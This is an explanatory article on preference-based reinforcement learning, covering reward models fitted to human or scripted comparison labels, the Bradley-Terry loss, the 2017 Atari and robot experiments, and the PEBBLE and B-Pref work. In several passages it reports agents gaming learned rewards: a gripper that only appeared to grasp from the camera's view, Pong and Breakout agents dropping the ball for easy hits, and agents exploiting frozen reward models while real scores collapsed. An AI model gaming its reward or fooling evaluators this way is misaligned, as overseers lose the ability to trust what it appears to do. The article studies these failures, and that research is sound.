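# Where Preference Labels Come From in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning, and What Each Method Assumes About Them

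## How preference labels train a reward model, and what must be assumed about them

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, from judgements of the form "this clip of behaviour is better than that one". In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (the angles of a robot's joints, say), takes an action and arrives in a new state. The policy is the rule that picks the action. Normally a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number, the reward, to each state and action. The return is the sum of rewards over a stretch of behaviour, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms do this using a value function, most commonly the Q-function, which estimates the expected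 return after taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from there.

Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the designer's reward function with one learned from comparisons. People, or a substitute for them, compare short clips of behavior. A neural network learns from these comparisons to predict a reward, and the agent trains on the predictions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. Most current work follows the form introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017).

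### Why people compare clips instead of writing a reward

Success in most real tasks is hard to define and measure. Rewarding only success also gives an untrained agent very little to learn from, so designers add rewards for intermediate steps. Agents then learn to collect these rewards without doing the task, a problem known as reward hacking.

In practice, designers set rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked teams with published driving systems how they had designed their rewards, and all eight that described their process had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) observed experts using this method and found that they fitted the reward too closely to one learning algorithm. The experts also judged each state and action in isolation, although the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards.

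Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, measured how much work it takes to set reward weights by hand. They asked eleven practitioners to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a craft must land between two flags. Five saw only the returns that their weights gave to some example clips. They changed the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of trials. The other six also saw a running score of how well their weights agreed with an expert's preferences. They made 44 changes on average, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of trials. The percentages are rough because the groups were small, but both groups did a lot of tuning for such a simple game.

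Language models can now do much of this tuning, and the rewards they write often beat human-written ones on benchmarks. Policies that score well can still behave badly, however. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems, and two of its authors rated the resulting behaviour. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. In a care task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with over three kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Two raters is a very small panel, though few people would dispute that pressing this hard is unacceptable.

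People can compare attempts at a task they could never demonstrate themselves, such as making a one-legged robot do a backflip. Christiano and colleagues also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent numerical scores. To test whether comparisons were also better training data, apart from being easier to give, they trained on exact scores supplied by a program instead. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, probably because rewards varied so widely in size that their exact values were hard to predict. On Atari video games, neither was consistently better.

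### The training loop

In each round, the agent acts under its current policy and the system records its states and actions. The method then takes short sequences, called segments, from the recording and pairs them to form queries. Christiano and colleagues used segments of one to two seconds. The simplest way to choose queries is at random. A common alternative, disagreement sampling, trains several copies of the reward-predicting network and picks the pairs on which their predictions differ most.

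A labeller, which may be a person, a program or an AI model, then picks one segment, marks the two as equal, or marks them as incomparable. A tie counts as half a vote for each segment, and incomparable pairs are left out of the data.

Next the method fits the reward model, a network that predicts a reward for each state and action, to all the labels collected so far. It adjusts the network until preferred segments tend to get higher total predicted rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then improves the policy using these predictions instead of a designer's reward. The updated policy generates new segments for the next round. Some implementations alternate these stages, while others run them at the same time.

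This design has two complications. First, the reward keeps changing while the policy trains on it. Second, the reward model is trained to rank pairs of segments but used to train a policy, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch can produce poor policies.

The loop has changed little since 2017. According to Muslimani and colleagues, most methods keep the original formulation and add only techniques that reduce the number of labels needed or improve policy training. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) still uses the same loop on a simulated robot arm, with a vision-language model (an AI model that takes in images as well as text) as the labeller.

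### Online and offline training

In the online setting, labelling and training happen together, so the labeller sees the agent's current behaviour. Christiano and colleagues tested how much this matters by using only labels from the start of training, so nobody judged the agent's later behaviour. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the task from the early clips, and the policy moved into situations that no label covered.

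Offline training allows no such correction. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which the agent has a fixed set of recorded behaviour without rewards, labels on some pairs of segments from it, and no further contact with the environment. The usual method fits a reward model to the labels, uses it to assign a reward to every recorded step, and then runs an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the resulting data. The reward model tends to overfit when there are few labels.

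Learning from recorded behaviour is safer and cheaper because a robot need not carry out a bad behaviour for someone to reject it. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that this approach can produce behaviour absent from the recordings. Their data showed a simulated point moving between random places in a maze. The point learned to circle the maze counter-clockwise from a small number of comparisons, although no recorded segment contained a full lap.

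In the same study, Shin and colleagues replaced every true reward in many standard offline benchmarks with zero or another constant, and the trained policies did about as well as before, or better. The policies' performance came mostly from the quality of the recorded behaviour. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned anything from its labels.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the cross-entropy loss

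To fit a reward model, a method needs a rule that turns predicted rewards into a predicted label. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Let $\hat R(A)$ be the sum of predicted rewards over segment A. Then the probability that a labeller prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}}$$

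The probability depends only on the gap between the two totals. It is one half when the totals are equal, and for the option with the higher total it approaches one as the gap widens. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single query is

$$L = -\,y \log P(A \succ B) - (1-y) \log P(B \succ A)$$

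where $y$ is 1 if the labeller chose A, 0 if B, and 0.5 for a tie. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the answer that came back. Minimising it over all queries is the same as finding the rewards under which the observed labels are most likely.

Suppose the model predicts a return of 2 for A and 1 for B. The gap is 1, so the probability of preferring A is 0.73. If the labeller picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller picks B, by mistake or because they wanted something else, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Picking B also produces a larger gradient with respect to the gap, because the gradient's size is one minus the probability the model gave the label. A label for A widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.27, while a label for B narrows it with one of size 0.73.

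These forces explain why the fit can live with some wrong labels. If the true gap is 1 and labellers behave as the formula describes, 27 labels in every 100 will favour B. The 73 small pulls one way and the 27 large pulls the other way then cancel exactly, and the model stays at the right answer. Trouble starts when errors arrive at some other rate, above all on pairs where the gap is wide:

| Gap in predicted return | Probability of preferring the higher | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if the label is flipped | Flipped, allowing for 10% random answers |
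|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 5.01 | 2.88 |

The last column shows a correction by Christiano and colleagues, who assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time because people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. The predicted chance of a wrong label then never falls below 5%, so no single label can add more than about 3.0 to the loss.

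Preference labels do not determine the reward's offset or scale. Adding the same number to every reward does not change the predicted preferences, because both segments have the same length and the additions cancel. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Many papers also multiply the reward gap between segments by a rationality coefficient, β, which represents how reliably the labeller picks the better segment. In the example, β = 2 raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88 and β = 0.5 lowers it to 0.62. But doubling β while halving every reward gives the same predictions, so a careful labeller with mild preferences cannot be distinguished from a careless one with strong preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating β requires a calibration task whose reward is already known.

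Training language models from human feedback uses the same fit, with two responses to a prompt instead of two segments (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### Six questions to put to any set of labels

The formula can be applied to labels from an expert, an inattentive contractor or random coin flips, so a reader has to know where the labels came from to interpret a result. Six questions cover most of what the reader needs to know about their source.

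1. Who labels? Researchers sometimes do it themselves, sometimes pay contractors, and sometimes ask an AI model. Very often they use a scripted teacher, a program that computes the benchmark reward (the test task's hand-written reward, which the agent never sees) and answers accordingly. These sources are not interchangeable. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an early language-model project in which researchers choosing among four options agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with their paid labellers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task.

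2. What does the labeller see? An agent in one well-known case learned behaviour that looked right only from the labellers' camera angle. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 for tabletop manipulation, but at only 0.36 for the care tasks and 0.26 for the humanoid. Contact force and forward speed are hard to judge from video.

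3. What quantity does the labeller compare? It could be the reward collected during the clip, the quality of the decisions in it, how close it ends to a goal, or how natural the movement looks.

4. How are the errors distributed? Papers usually give an error rate, the share of labels that contradict the benchmark reward. For human labels this measures disagreement, which need not be a mistake. The rate alone also hides a lot: 10% could mean one label in ten at random, or every label on one particular kind of clip.

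5. Do all the labels serve one objective? Several people may want different things, and one person's standards may drift over an afternoon.

6. Can the method ask for labels when it wants them, and how many? The number it may ask for is its feedback budget. Studies in the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues range from tens of labels to millions. A method that picks its own queries during training is also in a different position from one that inherits a finished set.

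### What the plain fit takes for granted

A method that uses the plain Bradley-Terry fit has already answered three of these, whether or not its designers thought about it.

The logistic preference model assumes that every label comes from one fixed reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the assumption formally: there is a single reward function whose differences, put through the logistic curve, give every preference probability. Cyclic preferences violate this assumption. Someone may prefer A to B because it is faster, B to C because it is smoother, and C to A because it is safer, and no three reward values can reproduce those preferences. Disagreement between people also violates it. If half the labellers firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, the model fits equal rewards to A and B, just as it would if every labeller were indifferent. More labels of the same kind would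 not reveal the disagreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the pooling of labellers as a social-choice assumption: the resulting score depends on whose comparisons were included and how the loss combined them, so it is not a neutral human preference. One person's preferences may also be unstable. Psychologists have found that people often construct preferences while answering, so the order of the questions, their wording and fatigue can all change the result.

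Fitting the reward model also assumes that people judge segments by summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the segment's partial return, and found that nearly all recent work assumed that preferences depend on nothing else. Under this assumption, how promising the situation was when the segment began or ended doesn't matter, and a lucky gamble is preferred to a sound decision that happened to yield less reward. Knox and colleagues propose regret instead, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour from the same start. The cross-entropy loss can't be used to choose between the two, because computing it requires first deciding what the preference probability depends on. Summing also carries two smaller assumptions, that the reward at each moment doesn't depend on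 what came before, and that reward early in the segment counts as much as reward at the end. A viewer who mostly remembers the last half-second violates the second assumption. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a scripted teacher with that habit by giving recent steps more weight.

Finally, fitting the model assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the gap in return, so two pairs with the same gap are equally easy to mislabel, whatever they show. The camera-angle case violates this assumption because the errors clustered on one kind of behaviour. Researchers call this feature-dependent noise, and it is worse than random errors because the wrong labels are consistent with one another. Random errors do not quite fit the assumption either. If labellers err on 10% of all pairs, however wide the gap, each pair taken alone implies a gap of log 9, about 2.2. But with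 three segments in order of quality, the gap between the best and the worst must equal the sum of the two smaller gaps, so no set of scores can match all three error rates.

Muslimani and colleagues point out that cross-entropy is not guaranteed to tolerate such noise. The guarantee requires the losses for the two possible answers to add up to a constant, but in the table above the cross-entropy losses add up to 1.4 at a gap of zero and 5.0 at a gap of five. Their own loss function meets this requirement, and under their conditions its best solution is the same with clean or noisy labels, provided that fewer than half the labels on any kind of pair are wrong.

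Perfect labels depart from the model in the opposite direction. An oracle, a scripted teacher that always prefers the segment with the higher benchmark reward, never makes the mistakes on close pairs that the formula predicts. Its answers show which segment has the higher reward, but not by how much. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that a labeller who errs more often on close pairs can supply more information, because the frequency of errors indicates how much better one segment is.

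None of this shows that the fit must fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry as a deliberately minimal model, which people use because it gives a simple loss, without assuming that human values are literally a single number. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues also reports a proof, for the related problem of inferring rewards from demonstrations, that the general form of this choice model tolerates a fair range of wrong assumptions about the human. That range has limits, and the proof does not directly cover labels on pairs of clips.

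## Paid human labellers in the 2017 Atari and simulated-robot experiments

Before 2017, most experiments with preference labels used small problems or rewards built from a few hand-picked features. Christiano and colleagues, a team from the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled preference learning up to neural networks on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They hid each task's reward from the agent and paid contractors to supply most of the human labels. The study is still useful because it directly compares human labels with an oracle's, though its agents are long out of date.

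### Who labelled, and what they were told

The contractors did not know the tasks or the algorithm beforehand. One of the researchers labelled two robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. The researchers also labelled all the behaviours that had no benchmark reward, including the study's best-known result, a backflip by a one-legged robot called Hopper.

| Task | Human labels | Labeller |
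|---|---|---|
| Each of eight robot tasks | 700 | Contractors, or a researcher for Reacher and Cheetah |
| Each of seven Atari games | 5,500 | Contractors |
| Hopper backflip | 900 | Researchers |
| Half-Cheetah moving forward on one leg | 800 | Researchers |
| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro, a racing game | About 1,300 | Researchers |

Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, listed the backflip among the behaviours a non-expert could teach, but its labels came from people who had designed the system. That difference may matter, because when five students with no robotics background labelled backflips for *RIME* (2024), they disagreed with a hand-written reward on nearly 40% of pairs.

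Clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. To choose the length, Christiano and colleagues timed people and looked for the shortest clips at which answering time grew in proportion to clip length. With very short clips, labellers spent most of their time working out what was going on. They put the cost of 5,000 labels at about $36, or five hours at the US minimum wage, against $25 for the computing. The backflip took less than an hour of labelling. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the result was less elegant.

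The contractors' instructions included much of what a designer would normally put into a reward function. For Hopper, contractors were to judge movement to the right first and use height to break ties. For Ant, a legged robot, they were to prioritize standing upright over speed. For Reacher, an arm that has to touch a target, they were to prefer a clip spent at a medium distance from the target over one spent partly near and partly far. Two such clips could tie if reward fell in proportion to distance, so this instruction amounts to a penalty that grows faster than distance. Atari labellers had to play each game for five minutes before starting, and then received a line or two on good and bad play.

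All contractors also had instructions to judge only events visible in the clip. The Atari instructions added that it did not matter how the agent had got into its situation or whether it had more lives left. This is close to a definition of partial return. Because the contractors were told to judge clips this way, the experiments cannot show whether people do so naturally.

Christiano and colleagues also removed the penalties for large torques (the turning forces at a robot's joints) from the standard rewards for the robot tasks, because labellers could not see torques on video. This probably brought the human labels closer to the benchmark reward than they would have been on the original tasks.

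### The 10% correction

To allow for careless answers, the loss function assumed that 10% of them are random. Half of those will be right by luck, which gives the 5% floor on the chance of a wrong label. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, wrote the correction as

$$P_e = 0.9P + 0.05$$

where $P$ is the Bradley-Terry probability and $P_e$ replaces it in the cross-entropy loss.

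Suppose the model predicts that segment A's return is 5 higher than B's, and the labeller picks B. The correction raises the probability of that answer from 0.0067 to 0.056, which cuts the loss from 5.0 to 2.9 and the gradient from 0.99 to 0.11. At this gap, one label for B balances 148 labels for A under the plain formula, but 17 with the correction.

This protection also means that accurate labels hardly change a model that is confident and wrong. With the correction, the pull of a contradicting label no longer keeps growing with the model's confidence. It peaks at a gap of about 1.5 and falls below 0.01 by a gap of 8.

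Christiano and colleagues tested six changes to their method, such as choosing queries at random or training a single reward model, but never switched the correction off, so its effect on the results is unknown. Matthew Rahtz left it out of his *Reproduction of OpenAI and DeepMind's Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* because he could not see how to implement it in a way that changed the gradients. It does change them if it is applied before taking the logarithm, as the example shows. Without the correction, he still trained one agent to play Pong from synthetic labels and another to keep level with other cars in Enduro from human labels. These tests are fairly easy, so they show only that the method can work without it. The correction is optional and off by default in imitation, an open-source library that implements the 2017 method.

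The size of the correction was reasonable, since Ibarz and colleagues estimated a labelling error rate of 5% to 10% in their own human experiments. The assumption that the errors are random is weaker, and the comparison with an oracle gives reason to doubt it.

### Human labels compared with an oracle's

On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 labels nearly matched agents trained on the benchmark reward. Getting the same result took as many human labels as oracle labels at best, and about twice as many at worst. On Atari, 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 from the oracle.

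Ibarz and colleagues repeated the comparison a year later on nine Atari games, six of them from the earlier study. Their agents first imitated recordings of an expert player and then learned from preferences, using a different reinforcement learning algorithm than the earlier study. An oracle supplied most of the labels because it allowed many more experiments. Lee and colleagues later built a benchmark on simulated teachers for the same reason. For the human runs, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning gave 3,400 or 6,800 labels per game.

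| Study | Task | Human labels against the oracle's | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Ant | Better | Labellers preferred upright robots |
| 2017 | Other robot tasks | Equal, or up to half as efficient | None for the group as a whole |
| 2017 | Enduro | Better | Labellers rewarded any progress towards passing a car |
| 2017 | Q*bert | Failed to beat the first level | Short clips are confusing |
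| 2017 | Most other Atari games | Similar or slightly worse | Mistakes, inconsistent contractors, uneven labelling rates |
| 2018 | Beamrider | Better | Probably labellers rewarding useful intermediate steps |
| 2018 | Breakout and Pong | Clearly worse | Labellers valued hitting the ball above scoring |
| 2018 | Montezuma's Revenge | Clearly worse | Labellers punished deaths, and the game is sensitive to mistakes |
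| 2018 | Other five games | Similar | |

Small differences in the 2017 results deserve little weight because each human result is a single run, while the oracle's results average three runs on Atari and five on the robots. The explanations for the weaker Atari results are guesses, and the conference version of the paper by Christiano and colleagues omits them. For example, contractors worked at irregular times, which could have bunched the labels around a few stages of training, but the team did not test this. Timing did have a visible effect on Hopper, where progress was irregular after one contractor departed from the usual schedule.

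The cases where people did better are easier to explain. An Enduro agent that acts at random rarely passes a car, so it learns almost nothing from the game's score. The contractors preferred clips in which the agent came closer to passing one, which amounts to reward shaping, or adding rewards for steps toward a goal. Their agent outscored one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own reward. The benchmark reward for Ant was also shaped, with a bonus for staying upright, but the reward learned from the contractors' preferences worked better.

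Some of this shaping needs no human insight. On the robot tasks, agents trained on 1,400 oracle labels did slightly better than agents trained on the benchmark reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model had learned to credit behaviour that usually comes just before a reward. Rahtz saw signs of the same thing in Pong, where a reward model trained on synthetic labels seemed to give a small reward each time the agent hit the ball.

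Reward shaping by human labellers often went wrong in the 2018 study. In Pong and Breakout, they put so much weight on hitting the ball that the agent sometimes gained by letting it drop and collecting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game in which dying costs no points, they marked down clips that showed a death, and the agent, which could avoid death by doing nothing, became passive. In Enduro, by contrast, getting closer to a car leads naturally to passing it. Ibarz and colleagues also found that labellers tried to encourage exploration by favouring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

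To separate such differences in aim from mistakes, Ibarz and colleagues added random errors to the oracle's labels. At 5% to 10%, their contractors' error rate, these errors had little effect in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes alone are therefore a poor explanation for the results in Pong and Breakout, where the labellers were consistent but wanted something other than the game's score. The 10% correction does little about this because it was designed for random errors.

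A disagreement between a person and the benchmark can also be harmless. In Q*bert, the player changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them. The reward model trained on human labels could not distinguish between covering one block and covering two in a 25-step clip, although the oracle's labels captured that difference. Over 1,000 steps, the models trained on human and oracle labels both tracked the true score well.

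### Agents that exploit a finished reward model

In both studies, people kept labelling while the agent trained. When labelling stopped early in Pong, the agent played endless volleys. Leike and colleagues attributed this to a reward model that predicted too much reward for situations nobody had labelled.

Ibarz and colleagues tested this more directly by freezing the reward model from the best run on each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any of the nine games, even though a frozen reward model ought to make learning easier by giving the agent a stable target from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse, with its predicted reward rising while its real score collapsed.

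Ibarz and colleagues point to timing as the cause. Their reward models matched the true score better over long stretches than over short ones, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. The oracle's labels also don't record the size of a difference, so a comparison between rewards of 10 and 11 gets the same label as one between 10 and 100. Wrong labels are probably not the cause, because the frozen models appear to come from runs labelled by the oracle.

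When labelling continued, the agents sometimes found similar loopholes, especially if the labels were noisy, and their scores dropped for a while. But the bad behaviour then appeared in new clips, the labeller ranked those clips lower, and the reward model changed. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. This is a risk for methods that learn from a fixed set of labels, because a reward model can look accurate on the labelled behaviour and still fail once an agent is trained to maximise its predictions.

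### How the studies answer the six questions

Christiano and colleagues reported who labelled each task, how many labels each run used, and when the labels arrived. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained agent, and the labelling rate fell during training. On Atari, they trained the reward model only on the latest 3,000 labels so that new behaviour would carry enough weight.

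It is also clear what the labellers saw, but they could not always tell from a clip what had happened in it. In the camera-angle case mentioned earlier, which OpenAI described alongside the paper, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object held its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. More labels from the same view would have rewarded this behaviour again. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

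The 2017 study made an explicit assumption about labellers' errors but did not measure how often they occurred. Readers can infer what quantity the labellers compared from the formula and the contractors' instructions. Christiano and colleagues noted that it would also have been reasonable to give some moments in a clip more weight than others.

Christiano and colleagues said almost nothing about whether the contractors shared a single objective. Contractors signed up for time slots on a spreadsheet, and several could label the same run. The database stored the two clips and the answer but not who gave it, and the reward model treated all the answers as one person's. Christiano and colleagues named inconsistency between contractors as a possible reason for the weaker Atari results, but did not report how often contractors agreed. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices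 of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, write that paid workers and researchers may differ in motivation as well as expertise, since a researcher labelling for their own model has reasons beyond money to answer carefully. They knew of no study that had measured how fatigue affects labels in this kind of training, although the Atari runs required thousands of near-identical judgements.

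## Scripted teachers: PEBBLE and the B-Pref benchmark

Few later studies relied on paid labellers as heavily as the 2017 experiments did. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) observe in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* that researchers mostly use scripted teachers to develop new methods. Two works from 2021 helped make this standard practice: PEBBLE, a training method, and B-Pref, a set of tasks and scripted teachers for comparing methods.

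Researchers use scripted teachers partly because they are faster than people. Running one algorithm ten times with 2,000 queries per run, for each of six kinds of labeller, requires 120,000 answers. At the 2017 contractors' pace of three to five seconds per answer, people would need 100 to 167 hours to label the queries for one algorithm on one task. A program answers immediately. It also applies the same standard in every run, so researchers can test two methods with an identical labeller.

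The other reason for using a program is that the true reward is known. Lee and colleagues begin their defense of simulation in B-Pref by pointing out that nobody has access to the reward function in a person's head. A researcher who trains an agent on human labels therefore has no exact reward to score it against. When the labels are computed from the benchmark reward, the researcher can score the agent on that same reward.

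### How PEBBLE works

Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel designed *PEBBLE* (2021) to learn more from each label and each step of experience. In the 2017 loop, the reward model learned little from the first queries, because an untrained agent moves at random and its clips look much alike. The 2017 agents also learned on-policy, which means they trained only on behaviour the current policy had just produced and discarded older experience.

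PEBBLE starts without any labels. For a while, the agent explores on an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r_{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s^k$ is the k-th nearest neighbour of state $s$ among the states the agent has visited. The reward is larger for states far from their neighbours, so the agent learns to pass through many different postures and movements. In B-Pref's experiments, this stage lasts 10,000 time steps. Ibarz and colleagues had dealt with the same problem by recording an expert player first, but good recordings are often too expensive to obtain.

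Labelling and reward fitting then follow the usual loop, but the policy trains with soft actor-critic. This off-policy algorithm stores past experience in a replay buffer and learns from the same steps many times.

Reusing old experience saves a lot of interaction with the environment, but it causes trouble when the reward model keeps changing, because each stored step carries the reward predicted at the time. Suppose an early reward model gave 0.8 to a step in which the robot topples forward, because toppling resembles fast movement. After more labels, the model gives the same step −0.3. If the buffer still holds 0.8, training still pushes the Q-function to value toppling highly. PEBBLE therefore recomputes the reward of every stored step each time it updates the reward model. This relabelling takes some computing but needs no new labels or interaction with the environment.

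With 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained directly on the benchmark reward. The human trainers in the study were the researchers themselves, who judged one-second clips for at most an hour, so there is no equivalent figure for labellers from outside the team.

### How SimTeacher answers a query

PEBBLE's three designers then worked with Anca Dragan on B-Pref. They considered it unrealistic to test methods only on an oracle, since people make mistakes, forget the start of a clip or see no difference between two clips. Their program, SimTeacher, computes the benchmark return of both segments and works through four steps:

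1. If neither return reaches a skip threshold, $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it gives no answer and the method discards the query.
2. If the two returns differ by less than an equality threshold, $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise it draws a preference at random, using the probability below.
4. It reverses that preference with probability $\epsilon$.

The probability in step 3 is the Bradley-Terry formula with two additions:

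$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R_\gamma(A) - R_\gamma(B))}}, \qquad R_\gamma(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

When the rationality coefficient β is 0, the program answers at random, and as β approaches infinity, it always picks the higher total. The discount γ reduces the weight of early steps in a segment of $H$ steps. B-Pref's six labellers are settings of these five parameters. One is the Oracle, and each of the other five differs from it in one way.

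| Labeller | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | Always picks the higher return |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Errs often on close pairs and rarely on clear ones |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten, however obvious the pair |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ > 0 | Gives no answer when both segments are poor |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}}$ > 0 | Declares a tie when the returns are close |
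| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

The Myopic labeller can reverse a preference without any randomness. For example, two three-step segments with rewards (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2.8) have sums of 5.0 and 4.8, so the Oracle picks the first. The Myopic labeller multiplies the three rewards by 0.81, 0.9 and 1, in that order. The totals become 4.33 and 4.51, so it picks the second. The effect is much stronger at the lengths B-Pref uses. In a 50-step segment, the first step has a weight of about 0.006, and the last seven steps carry just over half of the total weight.

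The two thresholds rise as the agent improves. Each equals a tenth of the current policy's average return per segment. If an agent earns 600 in a 1,000-step episode, it earns an average of 30 per 50-step segment, so each threshold is 3. At 900 per episode, each is 4.5. A human viewer's standards may also rise as the agent improves, but viewers don't know the agent's average return.

Lee and colleagues made the thresholds relative because reward sizes vary between tasks. But they kept β at 1 for every task, so the Stoc labeller makes fewer errors on tasks with larger rewards. If every reward in a task were five times larger, the labeller's error rate on a pair whose returns now differ by 1 would drop from 27% to less than 1%.

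### What the benchmark found

B-Pref has four tasks. Two are walking tasks for simulated robots, one with two legs (Walker) and one with four (Quadruped). The other two use a robot arm, which must press a button in one task and sweep an object into place in the other. The agent receives measurements of its state instead of images, and the benchmark rewards are frequent and reflect partial progress. Feedback budgets range from 500 to 2,000 queries for the walking tasks and from 10,000 to 20,000 for the arm tasks.

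Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with PrefPPO, their reimplementation of the 2017 method with a newer on-policy algorithm. They gave both methods the same exploration stage and disagreement sampling, and ran each setting ten times. The score for walking is the agent's return divided by the return of an agent trained on the benchmark reward, so a score of 1 means the two agents did equally well. The score for the arm is its success rate. They report the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the runs, so one failed or lucky run hardly affects the result.

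PEBBLE did better in most environments, with the largest gains on the arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal labellers but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, the two that give wrong answers at random.

The harm from Stoc is a little surprising, because its errors follow the same formula that the reward model fits, and such errors cancel out when there are many labels. But in 2,000 queries, the reward model may see a given kind of pair only a few times, too few for the proportions of right and wrong answers to be close to their expected values.

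On Quadruped, the Equal and Skip labellers were more useful than the Oracle. Ties probably help because they give some information about the size of the difference in return, which the Oracle's answers do not. When two segments are close, training on a tie pulls their predicted returns together, while training on the Oracle's answer pushes them apart. Skip removes comparisons between two poor segments, which may be of little use for learning to walk. Lee and colleagues did not test these explanations, and the advantage appeared only on hard tasks such as this one, so it does not show that vague labellers are better in general.

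B-Pref also tests whether a correction modelled on the 10% one from 2017 makes PEBBLE more robust to the Mistake labeller. The gains were marginal, but this is weak evidence about the original correction because the two work differently. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the model's predicted probability, while B-Pref softens the label, replacing 1 with 0.95 and 0 with 0.05. At a predicted gap of 5, softening reduces the gradient from a wrong label only from 0.99 to 0.94, whereas the 2017 correction reduces it to 0.11. Softening mainly stops the model from becoming overconfident when labels match its predictions. The experiment was also small, with one task, 500 queries and five runs.

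Two other design choices gave mixed results. On Quadruped, choosing pairs the reward model was uncertain about worked better than choosing random pairs, even though the Equal labeller marked more of the uncertain pairs as ties. Shifting questions earlier or later in training, without changing the total, made little difference on most tasks.

### The case for and against simulated labels

Lee and colleagues concede that their simulated labellers may not exactly match any real person. They changed each setting on its own to isolate its effect, but point out that anyone can combine flaws by setting several parameters at once. Testing flaws one at a time is a sensible way to find weaknesses. If a method fails when one answer in ten is wrong, its designers can find that out without hiring human labellers. But a method that copes with each flaw separately may still fail when they occur together.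 For example, a viewer who remembers only the end of a clip may also be more likely to declare a tie.

The 10% error rate is also rather low. Two Mistake labellers who err independently would disagree on 18% of pairs. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites a disagreement rate of about 25% between human labellers, a figure from work on language models. If two human labellers err independently and equally often, that rate implies that each errs on about 15% of pairs.

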